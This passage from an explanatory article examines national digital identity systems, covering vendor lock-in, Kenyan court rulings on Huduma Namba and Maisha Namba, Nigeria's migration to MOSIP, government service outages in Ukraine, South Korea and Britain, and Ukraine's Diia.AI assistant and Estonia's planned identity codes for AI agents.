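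A long contract spares the state frequent tenders, but while it runs, clerks get used to one set of screens, engineers learn one product, and banks and ministries connect their own systems to it. When Sierra Leone tried out a replacement, Vibbie's team adapted the new forms to the old way of working to avoid retraining its staff.

Meanwhile the equipment wears out. Uganda's old system was ten years old, and the authority could not get it working properly again even after searching for spare parts. Kisembo feared that one wrong move would lose all the data. Engineers needed about three months to copy the records to a temporary store before the migration could start. A country that delays replacing its system may therefore have to migrate when the old one is most likely to fail.

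### What buyers complained about

African identity authorities' top complaint was vendor lock-in in a 2018 survey by ID4Africa, a movement that brings those authorities together with their suppliers. Respondents also complained about unexpected costs and slow projects, but they were pleased with the systems' performance and the quality of the documents, according to Biometric Update's *Vendor lock-in hindering African identity projects*.

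More than 70% of the authorities wanted to manage their own data, yet most preferred to leave software interfaces and maintenance to consultants or contractors. Whoever maintains a system learns how it works, so handing over this work creates the dependence that many authorities disliked.

A later study by the Digital Impact Alliance looked at why governments in Latin America and the Caribbean still mostly buy closed systems. According to Biometric Update's *Open-source software for DPI market still largely underdeveloped, research finds*, the study concluded that the open-source products are mature enough, but that closed products have sales teams and support staff behind them. Officials worried about who would maintain open software and who would be responsible if it failed. The study relied on interviews and a workshop in 2025, so it is better evidence of what officials think than of what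 either kind of system costs.

### Kenya's Huduma Namba

In January 2019 a new Kenyan law created a single register of all citizens and resident foreigners, each of whom would get a number called Huduma Namba, or "service number". The law also let the state collect DNA and GPS coordinates. That March the government began collecting personal details and biometrics across the country. Idemia, the French company that had just taken over Estonia's card production, supplied the capture kits, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sue Idemia for failing to consider human rights risks*.

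Three human rights organisations went to court over the risk of exclusion, the lack of data protection and the secrecy around the software. One of them, the Nubian Rights Forum, represents a minority whose members have long had trouble getting Kenyan identity papers. Only government agencies and contractors such as Idemia could see the software, according to Laursen in *Countries Debate Openness of Future National IDs*.

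The government argued that publishing information about the system would put national data at risk, but one of its expert witnesses accepted under cross-examination that the government could safely share some details of the design. The Nubian Rights Forum also complained that nobody had explained how a person would discover, let alone correct, a false match made by an algorithm that was not public.

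The High Court of Kenya left most of this unresolved in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). The judges considered telling the state how to design its system beyond their jurisdiction and abilities. They rejected the complaint about secrecy because the petitioners had not formally requested the information. They also made no finding on how Idemia had won its work, because nobody had produced evidence of the tender. The petitioners had complained that no public record of the procurement existed, so the secrecy they objected to also weakened their case.

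Kenya is weaker evidence of supplier lock-in than Uganda. The state appears to have developed the software itself, and Idemia's documented role was to supply equipment. Outsiders could not inspect the software because the government kept it closed, which a state can do even with a system it fully controls.

The court found that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates without a specific law was unconstitutional. No regulations governed how the register operated or protected its data, so the court let the rest of the scheme go ahead only after the state had enacted comprehensive rules for it.

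### Who was at risk, and the card ruling

Thomas Fisher of the campaign group Privacy International, an expert witness for the petitioners, persuaded the judges that people without documents or with poor fingerprints could be left out. The judges said the new rules had to cover how to enrol these people, but did not estimate how many there were. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* predicted that the scheme would exclude millions of residents. This was a critic's forecast about a system that never came into full use.

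The judges found no discrimination against Nubians, because the law treated everyone alike. It required people to show identity documents issued under other laws, and the court said any problem with those laws belonged in a different case. A register built this way copies the gaps in the older one, so a Nubian woman whom officials had refused an identity card would be missing from the new register too.

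In November 2020 Kenya's government announced that it would begin issuing Huduma cards. It had just appointed a data commissioner and said it had met the requirements. Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, challenged the decision, and in October 2021 the High Court quashed it in *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021). The government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written study of a system's risks to people and how to reduce them. A 2019 law required one before any high-risk use of personal data.

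The government had collected the data months before that law came into force. The judge applied the law anyway, because the constitution already protected privacy, and ordered the government to complete the assessment before processing data or issuing cards. In 2022 the Court of Appeal refused to suspend the order, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

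The court stopped the cards because the government had not done an assessment, after arguments about the system's design had failed. Courts can easily check whether an assessment exists, but a complete assessment can still describe a bad system, so this ground gives people limited protection once the government starts completing assessments.

### The case against Idemia in France

A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" for managing the human rights risks of their business. In July 2022 the Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the French organisation Data Rights asked a Paris court to make Idemia improve its plan. They argued that governments could misuse Idemia's products, for example to discriminate against minorities. Idemia contested the case.

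The two sides settled the case through mediation. According to the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements*, Idemia expanded the plan's section on digital identity and accepted some of the organisations' comments, but they did not agree on key provisions about exclusion. The commission's legal officer said the result was "still far from what we hoped for". The settlement gave nothing to any individual Kenyan, but it showed that people affected by an identity system can challenge a foreign supplier in its home courts. This matters where the contract is secret and the supplier answers only to the government.

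### Maisha Namba

Kenya replaced Huduma Namba with a similar scheme, Maisha Namba. The High Court soon halted it, again for lack of an impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. When the court lifted the order in February 2024, 600,000 people were waiting for new or replacement cards (Biometric Update, *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*). A second suspension began in July 2024 and ended on 12 August, when the judge decided that a long halt was not in the public interest.

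The suspensions protected people's data but left others without identity cards because the government had tied ordinary card printing to the disputed scheme. If it had kept issuing the old cards, the court could have stopped the new scheme for as long as necessary without making anyone wait for a card.

Kenya produced over 1.5 million identity cards between January and May 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). But in June more than half a million cards lay uncollected in government offices (The Star, 2026, *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation*). By December 2026 the government wants many more hospitals to report births electronically, which will tie birth registration to Maisha Namba numbers (Macdonald, 2026, *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*).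 Any gap or error in a hospital's record could then affect the child's identity record from birth.

### Nigeria replaces its core system

Nigeria had issued about 124 million national identification numbers by October 2025. People need one for banking, SIM cards, pensions and social services. In July 2025 the National Identity Management Commission (NIMC) began moving the whole system to MOSIP, an open-source platform, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria moves to replace its National ID system*. The software is free, but the commission has tendered an $83 million contract to install and adapt it and move the data.

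The old system suffered periodic outages, and its critics blame the commission as much as the technology. Adeboye Adegoke, a digital rights advocate, said that past data breaches had exposed gaps the commission had never acknowledged. The commission replied that it was committed to protecting the database and pointed to a security certificate it has held since 2014. The certificate is weak reassurance, as Estonia's certified chips showed. Changing the core software also does little about leaks from banks or phone companies that have copied people's identity numbers. MOSIP can issue substitute numbers so that the real ones circulate less, which would help if banks and phone companies used them.

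The move itself could lock people out. The contractor has to copy each person's fingerprints, photograph and details, and new matching software has to build templates from them and search for duplicates. The new software may be unable to use a poor scan that the old software accepted, or may match two strangers whom the old software kept apart. If either error affected one record in a thousand, about 124,000 Nigerians would have a problem, and most would probably find out when a bank or phone company rejected them.

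Keeping the old system running alongside the new one would give these people a fallback, but the same person might then receive two identities. Uganda wanted to shorten its period of working in two systems partly for this reason. A sensible compromise is to stop new enrolments in the old system but keep using it for identity checks until the new one has proved reliable.

In late 2025 the commission said its migration was well planned, but it had published no timetable and would not name the contractor. It did say that it alone was responsible for identity management and would not shift that responsibility, so people who are locked out at least know which body to complain to. Without a timetable, though, banks and phone companies can't prepare a second way to check their customers.

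Uganda's experience is somewhat encouraging. The country moved about 28 million records to MOSIP, less than a quarter of Nigeria's number. Kisembo called this a technical success but said people judged the authority by how long they waited for a card, which was still 30 to 60 days.

### What MOSIP and OSIA make replaceable

The International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore launched MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, in 2018. India's Aadhaar inspired it, and charities led by the Gates Foundation paid for most of the early work. MOSIP supplies the core of an identity system, including enrolling people, creating identity numbers and authentication. Any country may use and change the code without paying a licence fee. The parts connect through published interfaces, so a country can keep the rest of the system if it replaces its fingerprint readers or its integrator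 (the company that assembles and adapts the system).

Countries that use MOSIP separately buy the software that matches fingerprints and faces, usually as a closed product from a company. MOSIP's marketplace lists more than 80 technology suppliers and over 25 integrators. MOSIP checks that their products connect properly, but the basic check does not fully measure how accurately they match, and MOSIP advises countries to test this themselves. Standard data formats make it easier to change matching software, though the new software still has to process every record again.

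OSIA, the Open Standards Identity API, is a set of rules for how the parts of an identity system, such as a birth register, a population register and a matching engine, should exchange data. It does not supply any of those parts. The Secure Identity Alliance, whose members include Idemia and other large suppliers, launched it in 2019. A company can follow OSIA and keep its code secret. A state could then swap one closed product for another, but its engineers still could not inspect the code of either. The head of Nigeria's identity commission at the time chaired OSIA's advisory board, six years before the commission began moving to MOSIP.

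OSIA's backers criticised MOSIP at the launch. In Biometric Update's *Two ideas to break down vendor lock-in in foundational biometric ID systems*, Debora Comparin of Idemia argued that code is a minor part of what suppliers charge for, and that countries still have to pay for customisation, installation, support and maintenance. Idemia had an obvious interest in saying so. But Yodahe Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's MOSIP-based system and recommends the platform, agrees that open source is "free to license" but not "free to run". The OSIA and MOSIP groups both said a country could use the two together.

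### How far MOSIP has spread

MOSIP reported 29 partner countries and more than 161 million registered people at the end of 2025. The country figure overstates adoption, because some partners have only run a pilot, which may involve two or three thousand people whose records the country then discards. The Philippines has the largest working system. The table shows how differently five African countries use the platform, using figures mostly from their own officials.

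| Country | Use of MOSIP | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | New national identity system | More than 32 million people registered |
| Morocco | Register for social benefits, separate from the national identity card | More than 23 million of about 37 million people |
| Uganda | Replacement for a closed system | About 28 million records moved |
| Sierra Leone | Replacement for a closed system | Pilot finished, national rollout in preparation |
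| Nigeria | Replacement for the existing system | Migration began in July 2025 |

Ethiopia's experience shows that independence requires a country to have its own engineers. Ethiopia's team downloaded the code and began adapting it before the country had any formal agreement with MOSIP. They now run the platform and integrate it themselves, and Zemichael said doing both at once was hard. A country without such a team would have to pay an integrator, and could become as dependent on that integrator as the Netherlands is on Solvinity.

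### Whether neutrality is real

The lawyer Timi Olagunju told TechCabal that Nigeria's weakness was the commission, not MOSIP, and that without a transfer of skills Nigeria would have "simply swapped one sovereign system for another". He also warned that if Nigeria ran the platform on a foreign company's cloud without strict rules on where the data stays, the company would gain much of the real control. Ethiopia keeps its data in its own data centres, so this risk depends on the contract a country signs.

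Someone in Nigeria's identity verification industry, who asked not to be named, was harsher, saying that the commission had not consulted local companies and asking why Nigeria should adopt a platform that rich countries do not use. Rich countries mostly built their systems before MOSIP existed, so the fact that they don't use it is weak evidence about its quality. The complaint about consultation is fairer, even though it comes from an industry that may lose business. If local companies don't learn to maintain the platform, the commission will have fewer alternatives when the integrator's contract ends.

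Procurement affects vendor dependence as much as software does. The Philippines held separate tenders for fingerprint readers, matching software and integration so that it could replace one supplier without losing the others. Nigeria put installation, connecting the matching software and migrating the data into one $83 million contract. A single contractor is easier to hold responsible if the parts fail to work together, which is an advantage during a migration, but it will also know more about the finished system than anyone else. Nigeria could reduce this risk by requiring the contractor to train the commission's staff, and by having those staff make some changes alone before the final payment.

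Heavy adaptation can also create dependence. MOSIP comes with 10 data fields for each person, while Uganda's version has up to 150, along with rules that separate citizens from foreigners. Uganda owns these changes and can alter them when it wants, but few people outside the country will know how they work. MOSIP's future also depends partly on donors. It costs about $5 to 7 million a year to run, and the Gates Foundation, whose current grants end in 2028 and 2029, plans to scale back some of its related work by 2030. The code would remain available without donors, but someone would still have to fix it.

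### A flaw in shared code

On 25 November 2026 India's national computer emergency team warned that a critical flaw in DIGIT, another open-source platform, could let an outsider read, change or delete records. Governments use DIGIT, which is developed by the Indian non-profit eGov Foundation, to register births and deaths, collect taxes and run water services. It is not an identity system, but a birth record is often a person's first proof of identity.

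DIGIT runs in ten countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia, and more than 20,000 municipal bodies in India use it, according to *Госуслуги с брешью на 9,3 балла* (Antipov, 2026). The harm the flaw could do depends on how many of them run the affected version. Nobody has confirmed a mass theft of citizens' data, and the developers have published a corrected version.

Closed products carry the same kind of risk, since the faulty chip in Estonia's cards was also in at least a billion other devices. But Estonia waited months for a clear warning because the news had to pass from one company to another. With DIGIT, the warning and the repair were public at once, and any government could install the new version without asking a supplier. Attackers can also read the warning and compare the old code with the new, so publishing a repair increases the risk to every authority that has not installed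 it.

How quickly an authority installs a repair therefore depends on its staff. Many municipalities use a copy of DIGIT that a state or national government runs for them, so one update can protect hundreds of towns, but they can all be exposed if it is late. An authority that has changed the code heavily must first check that the repair works with its version, and it needs engineers who understand both the repair and the changes.

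## Central services that went offline: Ukraine in 2024, South Korea in 2025, Britain in 2026

An authority that cannot repair a system immediately can switch it off, as Britain's benefits department did in November 2026 after detecting an attack. Sometimes the authority has no choice, as when attackers hit Ukraine's state registers in December 2024 and when a South Korean government data centre caught fire in September 2025. In each country, one organisation ran services that millions of people needed. The harm depended less on what caused the outage than on what people could still do by phone, on paper or with a different document.

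### Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack hit the registers of Ukraine's justice ministry. A state enterprise, National Information Systems, runs about 60 of these registers, which record births, marriages and deaths, who owns land and buildings, and who may sign for a company. Olha Stefanishyna, then the justice minister, blamed Russia and called it the largest external attack on the registers in recent times. The ministry suspended access to them while technicians assessed the damage.

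Ukrainians could still prove their identity with Diia, the state app that holds digital passports and driving licences, because bodies other than the justice ministry maintain the registers behind those documents. But people could not use the app for anything that needed the ministry's data, such as registering a business.

Registry offices kept recording births, deaths and marriages on paper, to be typed in later. This worked because clerks were mostly adding new facts. Paper could not replace the property register, which notaries have to check to confirm that the seller owns the flat and that no court has frozen it, so property sales largely stopped.

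Stefanishyna first estimated that full recovery would take about two weeks. The ministry began reopening the most urgent registers around the end of December and announced on 20 January 2025, 32 days after the attack, that it had restored all the registers. Recovery takes longer than copying the data back because technicians must also make sure that the copy is clean and the intruder is gone, and then add whatever clerks recorded on paper in the meantime.

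A pro-Russian hacker group, XakNet, claimed to have stolen the data and deleted it, along with backups stored in Poland. The ministry said it could restore everything. Both had reason to promote their own version, but the registers reopened with their records, which is good evidence that usable copies survived. Ukraine's security service opened a criminal case and suspected Russian military intelligence. Investigators in such a case look for the attackers, so they don't have to establish whether the ministry had protected the registers properly.

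### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room in Daejeon, at the National Information Resources Service, which hosts much of the South Korean government's computing. Workers were disconnecting the backup batteries so that the agency could move them away from the servers, partly to reduce the risk of fire. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put out the fire. It destroyed 96 systems, and the agency shut down the rest of the centre to protect the equipment.

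South Korea's interior ministry first counted 647 systems offline, then raised the number to 709 two weeks later. The first count was low because the agency's inventory software, which held its list of systems, was in the building that burned and had also gone down. Estonia had faced a similar problem because it had no complete list of the services that depended on its identity card.

The outage disrupted the mobile version of the national identity card, and airports advised passengers to bring a physical document. Plastic cards were still valid, but banks also could not reach the service that confirms a resident card is genuine, so customers could not use their cards to open accounts remotely. The financial regulator pointed them to other documents that banks could still check, such as a driving licence. Government24, the main website for official certificates, was back within about three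 days, and local offices handled some requests in person.

Most of the Daejeon systems had backup copies of their records, but Korean press reports suggested that fewer than one in ten had a standby system, a second set of machines ready to take over. The government had built another data centre in Gongju as a backup site, but it was not yet in operation. The agency had earlier said that it could recover within three hours if it lost the Daejeon centre. After two weeks only about a third of the systems were working, and the last ones returned around the end of December, three months after the fire.

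One system, an online store for officials' work files called G-Drive, had neither kind of protection and lost 858 terabytes saved by about 125,000 civil servants. The ministry said the store was too large to back up elsewhere. That is hard to accept, since 858 terabytes would fit on about 30 of the largest hard drives on sale that year. A proper backup needs more than the drives, but a national government should be able to afford one.

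Several parties shared responsibility. Police found that workers had disconnected the batteries without cutting all the power, and that the contractor that won the job had improperly passed the work to another company. The batteries were past their ten-year warranty, and an inspection in 2024 had recommended replacing them. Days after the fire, the Board of Audit and Inspection, the national auditor, published its findings on a 2023 outage at the same agency, criticising the agency for missing warning alarms and managing ageing equipment poorly. The government had tightened the rules for private companies after a battery fire in 2022 took down KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, but had not protected its own systems to the same standard.

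### Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits in Britain, detected a cyberattack on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. The next morning DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and that regular payments would continue. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access, ABC News reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister's office had said on Friday that nothing suggested attacks on other departments.

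The shutdown covered nine benefits, including the state pension and Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes, according to Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*. It also affected Tell Us Once, which lets families report a death to several parts of government at once. About 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not open their online journals, where they report changes and exchange messages with staff, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

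The most important thing the department got right was to keep making about 2.5 million payments a day. The first day was a poor test of this, because Friday's payments had already gone out earlier in the week, according to a Guardian report cited in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a chronology of press coverage. Payments were still going out the following Tuesday, which is better evidence that the payment system could run without the websites. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told Parliament that any missed payments were unrelated to the attack.

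People who needed to do more than receive a payment had to phone or visit. Self-employed claimants must report their earnings every month, so the department either asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager call them, according to *Department for Work and Pensions* (Davies and Greenwood, 2026), a written parliamentary question and its answer. The answer also described the shutdown as part of "well-rehearsed plans". The department promised not to penalise anyone for a missed appointment or an update they could not make online, a rule that Indian ration shops lacked when the fingerprint machine failed.

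From Monday the department put 600 extra people on its phone lines. At 40 calls each, they could take 24,000 calls a day, or one for every 350 Universal Credit claimants. That may be enough when most people only have to wait for a payment, but the phone lines could not replace the website for long. The Universal Credit helpline normally opens only on weekdays, so it was of little use on the first weekend.

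Universal Credit accounts came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, but *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026) reported that the department still could not check new claimants' identity documents online. Staff had to check them by phone or in person. Existing claimants could therefore log in again, while new claimants, who may have had no income at all, still depended on a slower manual check. The services for pensions and for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, were still offline that day. The next day, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that access to Universal Credit might be intermittent at first.

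According to Peters, the department also said nobody would lose money because of what they could not do during the outage. Most new claims can be backdated to the day the person first tried. But Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with benefits and debt, warns that claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance cannot be backdated. People can still start those claims by phone, so those most at risk of losing money are disabled people who could not get through. Citizens Advice tells them to write down when they called and how long they waited, which leaves claimants to prove that the phone line failed.

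### What is still unknown about the British attack

The government has not named a suspect or described how the attackers got in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). He did not explain whether people had used AI tools or an AI agent had carried out the attack. Downing Street was more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Speed alone is weak evidence, because attackers have long used ordinary automation, but officials may have evidence they cannot publish.

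It is also unclear whether anyone took personal data. Some of the affected systems held such data, but Burnham and the department said there was no evidence of theft so far. In the first week after an attack, this may only mean that investigators have not finished looking.

Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation and a quick review of every department's defences. Martin notes that it is unclear how the investigation differs from the usual procedure. The government already knew that its defences were weak. In its January 2026 action plan, it conceded that it could not keep its earlier promise to protect all public bodies from known vulnerabilities by 2030.

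The department has not given a date for restoring everything. Its rehearsed plan worked for switching services off, which took less than a day. The investigators would need to find out whether anyone had also rehearsed switching them on again and, to judge the harm, how many people tried to claim and gave up.

### Stopping a credential, a service or a platform

An operator that finds a serious fault can disable particular credentials, one service, or the platform that many services share. Estonia took the first approach when it suspended the certificates of its faulty cards in stages. Disabling particular credentials leaves everyone else unaffected, but the operator has to know which ones are bad. Taking down one service, such as Universal Credit accounts, lets the others continue. If the operator does not know how far an intruder has got, it has to stop the shared platform. A fire in the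 building also forces a platform shutdown.

A shutdown at the platform level does more harm because it affects more people and can remove the alternatives along with the main route. If a website and a phone line both read the same register, closing the register leaves the phone staff with nothing to look up. The British helplines were useful because staff could still take information and get payments processed while the websites were closed.

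The table shows who could still get what they needed in each shutdown, and who probably could not.

| Shutdown | Another route stayed open | Little or no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | Parents registering a birth, on paper | People buying or selling a home |
| South Korea, 2025 | Bank customers with a driving licence | Officials whose only copy of a file was on G-Drive |
| Britain, 2026 | Existing claimants, whose payments continued | Disabled people who could not get through to make a claim |

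The harm also depends on how long the stop lasts and whether the losses can be repaired later. A Universal Credit claimant who waits six days for a payment eventually receives the money backdated, though one without savings may have to borrow or go without food in the meantime. A home sale that falls through because the notary could not check the register may be lost permanently. An operator that wants to be able to stop quickly should therefore find out in advance which users have no other route, and create one for them. Otherwise officials will hesitate to stop a dangerous system because of the harm the stop would do, as Estonia's government did in September 2017.

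### One login or several

In the United States, the argument over central services has turned to Login.gov, the shared login that the General Services Administration runs for federal websites. In *Cyberattacks Expose the Risks of Centralized Digital IDs*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Fund (2026) argues against making it the universal federal login. Fund writes that a single login is convenient, but that one breach or outage can lock people out of several services. Fund argues that the government should instead set strict privacy and security standards and let certified providers compete, so that no platform becomes indispensable.

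The incidents at the start of the article include attacks on a bank, three spy agencies and a Treasury bureau. None of these was a failure of a shared login, so they show only that large organisations get hacked. The three shutdowns above do not strongly support the article's argument either. Five competing logins would not have helped a British claimant, because the service behind the login was closed. Ukraine's notaries could not use the property register, and a second way to log in would not have restored it.

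When the login itself fails, the benefit of having competing providers depends on how people use them. Suppose each provider is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. With one provider, everyone is locked out for those nine hours. With five providers that each serve a fifth of the population, an outage at one locks out only a fifth of people, but there are five times as many outages, so the average person still loses nine hours. The average improves only if people have accounts with two providers that fail independently, because both would then be down together for about half a minute a year. Providers that share a data centre or a certificate company will not fail independently.

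Security can get worse with more providers. If any provider may vouch for anyone, a fraudster can impersonate someone by opening an account in that person's name at the provider with the weakest checks, however strict the others are. Each provider also needs its own security staff and holds its own copies of identity documents, so there are more places to defend.

Fund's answer to uneven standards is to enforce them, but enforcement is difficult even with one provider. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, its internal watchdog, found that the agency had told other agencies that Login.gov met a federal identity-checking standard when it did not. If the government failed to enforce the standard on its own service, it would have more trouble enforcing it on several companies, each of which could gain customers by making sign-up easier. But the episode also supports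 Fund's complaint about monopoly, because when an agency runs the only login, dissatisfied customers have no competitor to switch to.

Britain tried competition among identity providers with GOV.UK Verify, launched in 2016, which let people choose a government-certified private company to check their identity. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported in 2019 that 3.6 million people had signed up against a target of 25 million, and that fewer than half of attempts to verify an identity succeeded. Only 38% of Universal Credit claimants managed to verify theirs online. The competition did not last, mainly because the market depended on the government paying for each user. Most of the companies left, leaving two by 2020, and the government closed the scheme in 2023.

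A smaller version of Fund's idea looks more practical. The US Department of Veterans Affairs accepts both Login.gov and ID.me, a private service, so a veteran with both accounts can switch if one fails. Two providers are few enough for the government to audit properly. This only helps people who open the second account before they need it, and most will not unless the department prompts them when they sign up for the first.

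## AI assistants, AI agents and AI law in state identity systems

Diia, Ukraine's state app, still let people prove their identity during the 2024 attack on the justice ministry's registers. Users who log in can now ask its AI assistant, Diia.AI, for official documents in their own words. If a user types that she needs proof of where she lives, Diia.AI issues the certificate within minutes. The login establishes who she is, and an AI model interprets her request, so the state depends on the company that supplies the model.

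### What Diia.AI can do

In September 2025 the assistant opened on the Diia website, where it could advise on public services and issue one document, a certificate of income. The government added it to the phone app in May 2026, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In the app, it issues certificates of residence for adults and children, tells people when they have received a traffic fine, and gives them a link to pay it. The ministry described it as an open test version that was still learning.

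Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini models, which Google hosts on its cloud. The ministry named the version as Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister, explained the main safeguard in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. Diia's own software replaces personal data with codes before a request goes to the model, then restores the data in the reply before the citizen sees it. According to the OECD's directory of AI policies, data from state registers never goes to the cloud, and a filter blocks suspicious requests. These descriptions suggest that the model picks the service, while the state's own servers look up the record and fill in the certificate.

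This is a sensible division of work, because a model that never handles someone's income can't misstate it. It can still misunderstand a request, and in its announcements the ministry reports how many people used the assistant but not how often it chose the wrong service. In the first two weeks 20,000 people sent 64,000 messages, according to the ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026). By May 2026 the assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over 6 million requests, about 17 for each certificate. That ratio doesn't measure how often the assistant failed. Bornyakov said that a very large share of the requests were attempts to trick the assistant, which led the developers to add another layer of protection. Other people presumably only wanted advice.

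If the chatbot can't help, people can still use the ordinary menu. On the day of release, a quarter of requests for income certificates came through the chat, and the rest came by other routes. Diia's support team has a separate AI consultant, which handles 85% of questions and leaves the hardest to human operators, according to dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*.

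The menu is the more important fallback, and future services may not have one. Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, said in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) that Diia.AI might later include services that work only in chat. Bornyakov also plans voice commands for selling a car or registering a new address. Someone who gets the wrong certificate can ask again, but a wrongly registered sale would be much harder to undo. For services like these, citizens should have to confirm the details on screen before the request goes through.

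### A model that its supplier can replace

Google Cloud's documentation gave 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, just under 16 months after its release. Software that requests a retired model gets an error message. The date fell nine months after Diia.AI opened and less than three weeks after it reached the phone app. The ministry's May announcement mentions only "Gemini", without giving a version, so the ministry may already have switched. If it hadn't, it had to do so by June, assuming Google kept to its date.

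The faulty chips in Estonia's ID cards stayed the same after the police board issued them, so the state, not the supplier, could decide when to suspend the cards. But a government that rents an AI model can't keep using an old version past the date the company sets. Google also offers model names that automatically switch to a newer version, so a government's assistant could start running on a different model without the government changing anything.

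A new model may handle the same request differently. Suppose a father asks for "a paper showing that my son lives with me". The old model might offer the son's certificate of residence, while the new one might offer the father's. With a conventional program, engineers could compare the old and new rules line by line. The ministry cannot do that with Gemini, because Google does not give customers the model's parameters, and nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's answers by reading them.

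The ministry can still test the replacement. It could keep a few thousand past requests with their correct answers and run them through both models. If the new model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a mistake, the ministry can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. But if a minority group makes 1% of requests, the sample contains only about 30 of theirs, and 30 correct answers show only that the error rate for that group is probably below 10%. The ministry would have to test small groups separately, with many more of their requests. Google sensibly tells customers to test every critical feature before they switch, but it leaves that work to them.

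The replacement may also be worse or more expensive. On Google's developer forum, Greg_G wrote in *Model deprecations and replacements* that the next Flash model cost four times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that the model at the old price often got stuck repeating itself. Another developer, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, needed processing to stay in Canada and could not find a replacement that Google would run there. Two forum posts don't show how common these problems are, but a government with a tight budget or a law on where its data may go could easily face the same ones. Finding a good replacement is also harder for smaller languages. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which tests models in Estonian, found that quality varies and that simpler, cheaper models often do worse.

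Changing models is still much easier than moving the Dutch login system to another operator, which would take 6 to 12 months. Ukraine controls the registers, the login and the software between the citizen and the model, so it could connect another company's model and keep it tested as a reserve. It could also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. It would then decide when to change versions, but it would need the hardware and the engineers, and it still could not tell from the files why the model gave a particular answer. Without a reserve, the ministry is also exposed to US orders like the one that suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

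### Estonia's identity codes for AI agents

Diia.AI belongs to the state, but people are also starting to use their own AI agents. An agent is software that can plan steps and use other systems to complete a task, such as filing a tax return. The simplest way to let an agent do this is to give it the person's login, which also lets it do everything else the person can do with that login.

In June 2026 Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up, agreed that Estonia would create digital identities, or "AI ID codes", for AI agents, and Michal backed the proposal, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A person or company could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or spending up to a fixed amount. CPO Magazine compares the code to a tracking number attached to a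 record of the agent's permissions. The code would not give the agent the rights of a person.

Almost everything beyond the decision is still a plan. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), which led the response to the 2017 card flaw, is working out how public services would check an agent's authority. According to its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the project runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million, and will test one complete service. As of October, RIA had not set a date for consulting suppliers. The Eesti.ai initiative deals with how a person gives an agent that authority.

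RIA distinguishes between an agent reading information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for the next. The distinction matters most for signatures, because an agent that could sign freely could commit its owner to a contract.

Nobody has yet decided who would pay for an agent's mistakes. Michal said it must be clear who is ultimately responsible, and RIA wants every action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. But Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, pointed out in June that the government had not said who would be responsible if an authorised agent lost money or mishandled data.

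Suppose a baker lets an agent pay suppliers up to €500, and it pays a forged invoice for €400. The record would show that the agent acted for her and within its limit, so the bank did nothing wrong, but not whether the baker, the company that sold the agent or the company behind the model should bear the loss. A €900 payment would be a simpler case, because the bank should have refused it. The codes could establish what happened, and the limits could prevent the largest losses, but Estonia still needs a rule or contract to decide who bears the loss when a payment is within the limit.

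RIA also wants people to be able to withdraw an agent's permission, just as the police board can revoke a card's certificate. This works if one agent misbehaves, but if a flaw turned up in a model that thousands of agents used, the state would need records of which model each agent ran on to stop only the affected ones. RIA is still working out what services will need to know about agents, and that should include the model and its version.

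RIA also argues that without a shared system of its own, Estonia's services could come to depend on foreign companies' closed products. The codes would keep the permissions under Estonian control, but the agents would probably still run on a few large companies' models. The codes may also not work outside Estonia. Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents* reports that other EU members had opposed new rules on the subject, citing "regulatory fatigue". It suggests that the EU's planned identity wallets, apps for proving one's identity across the Union, might offer a way round this.

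### What the AI Act requires

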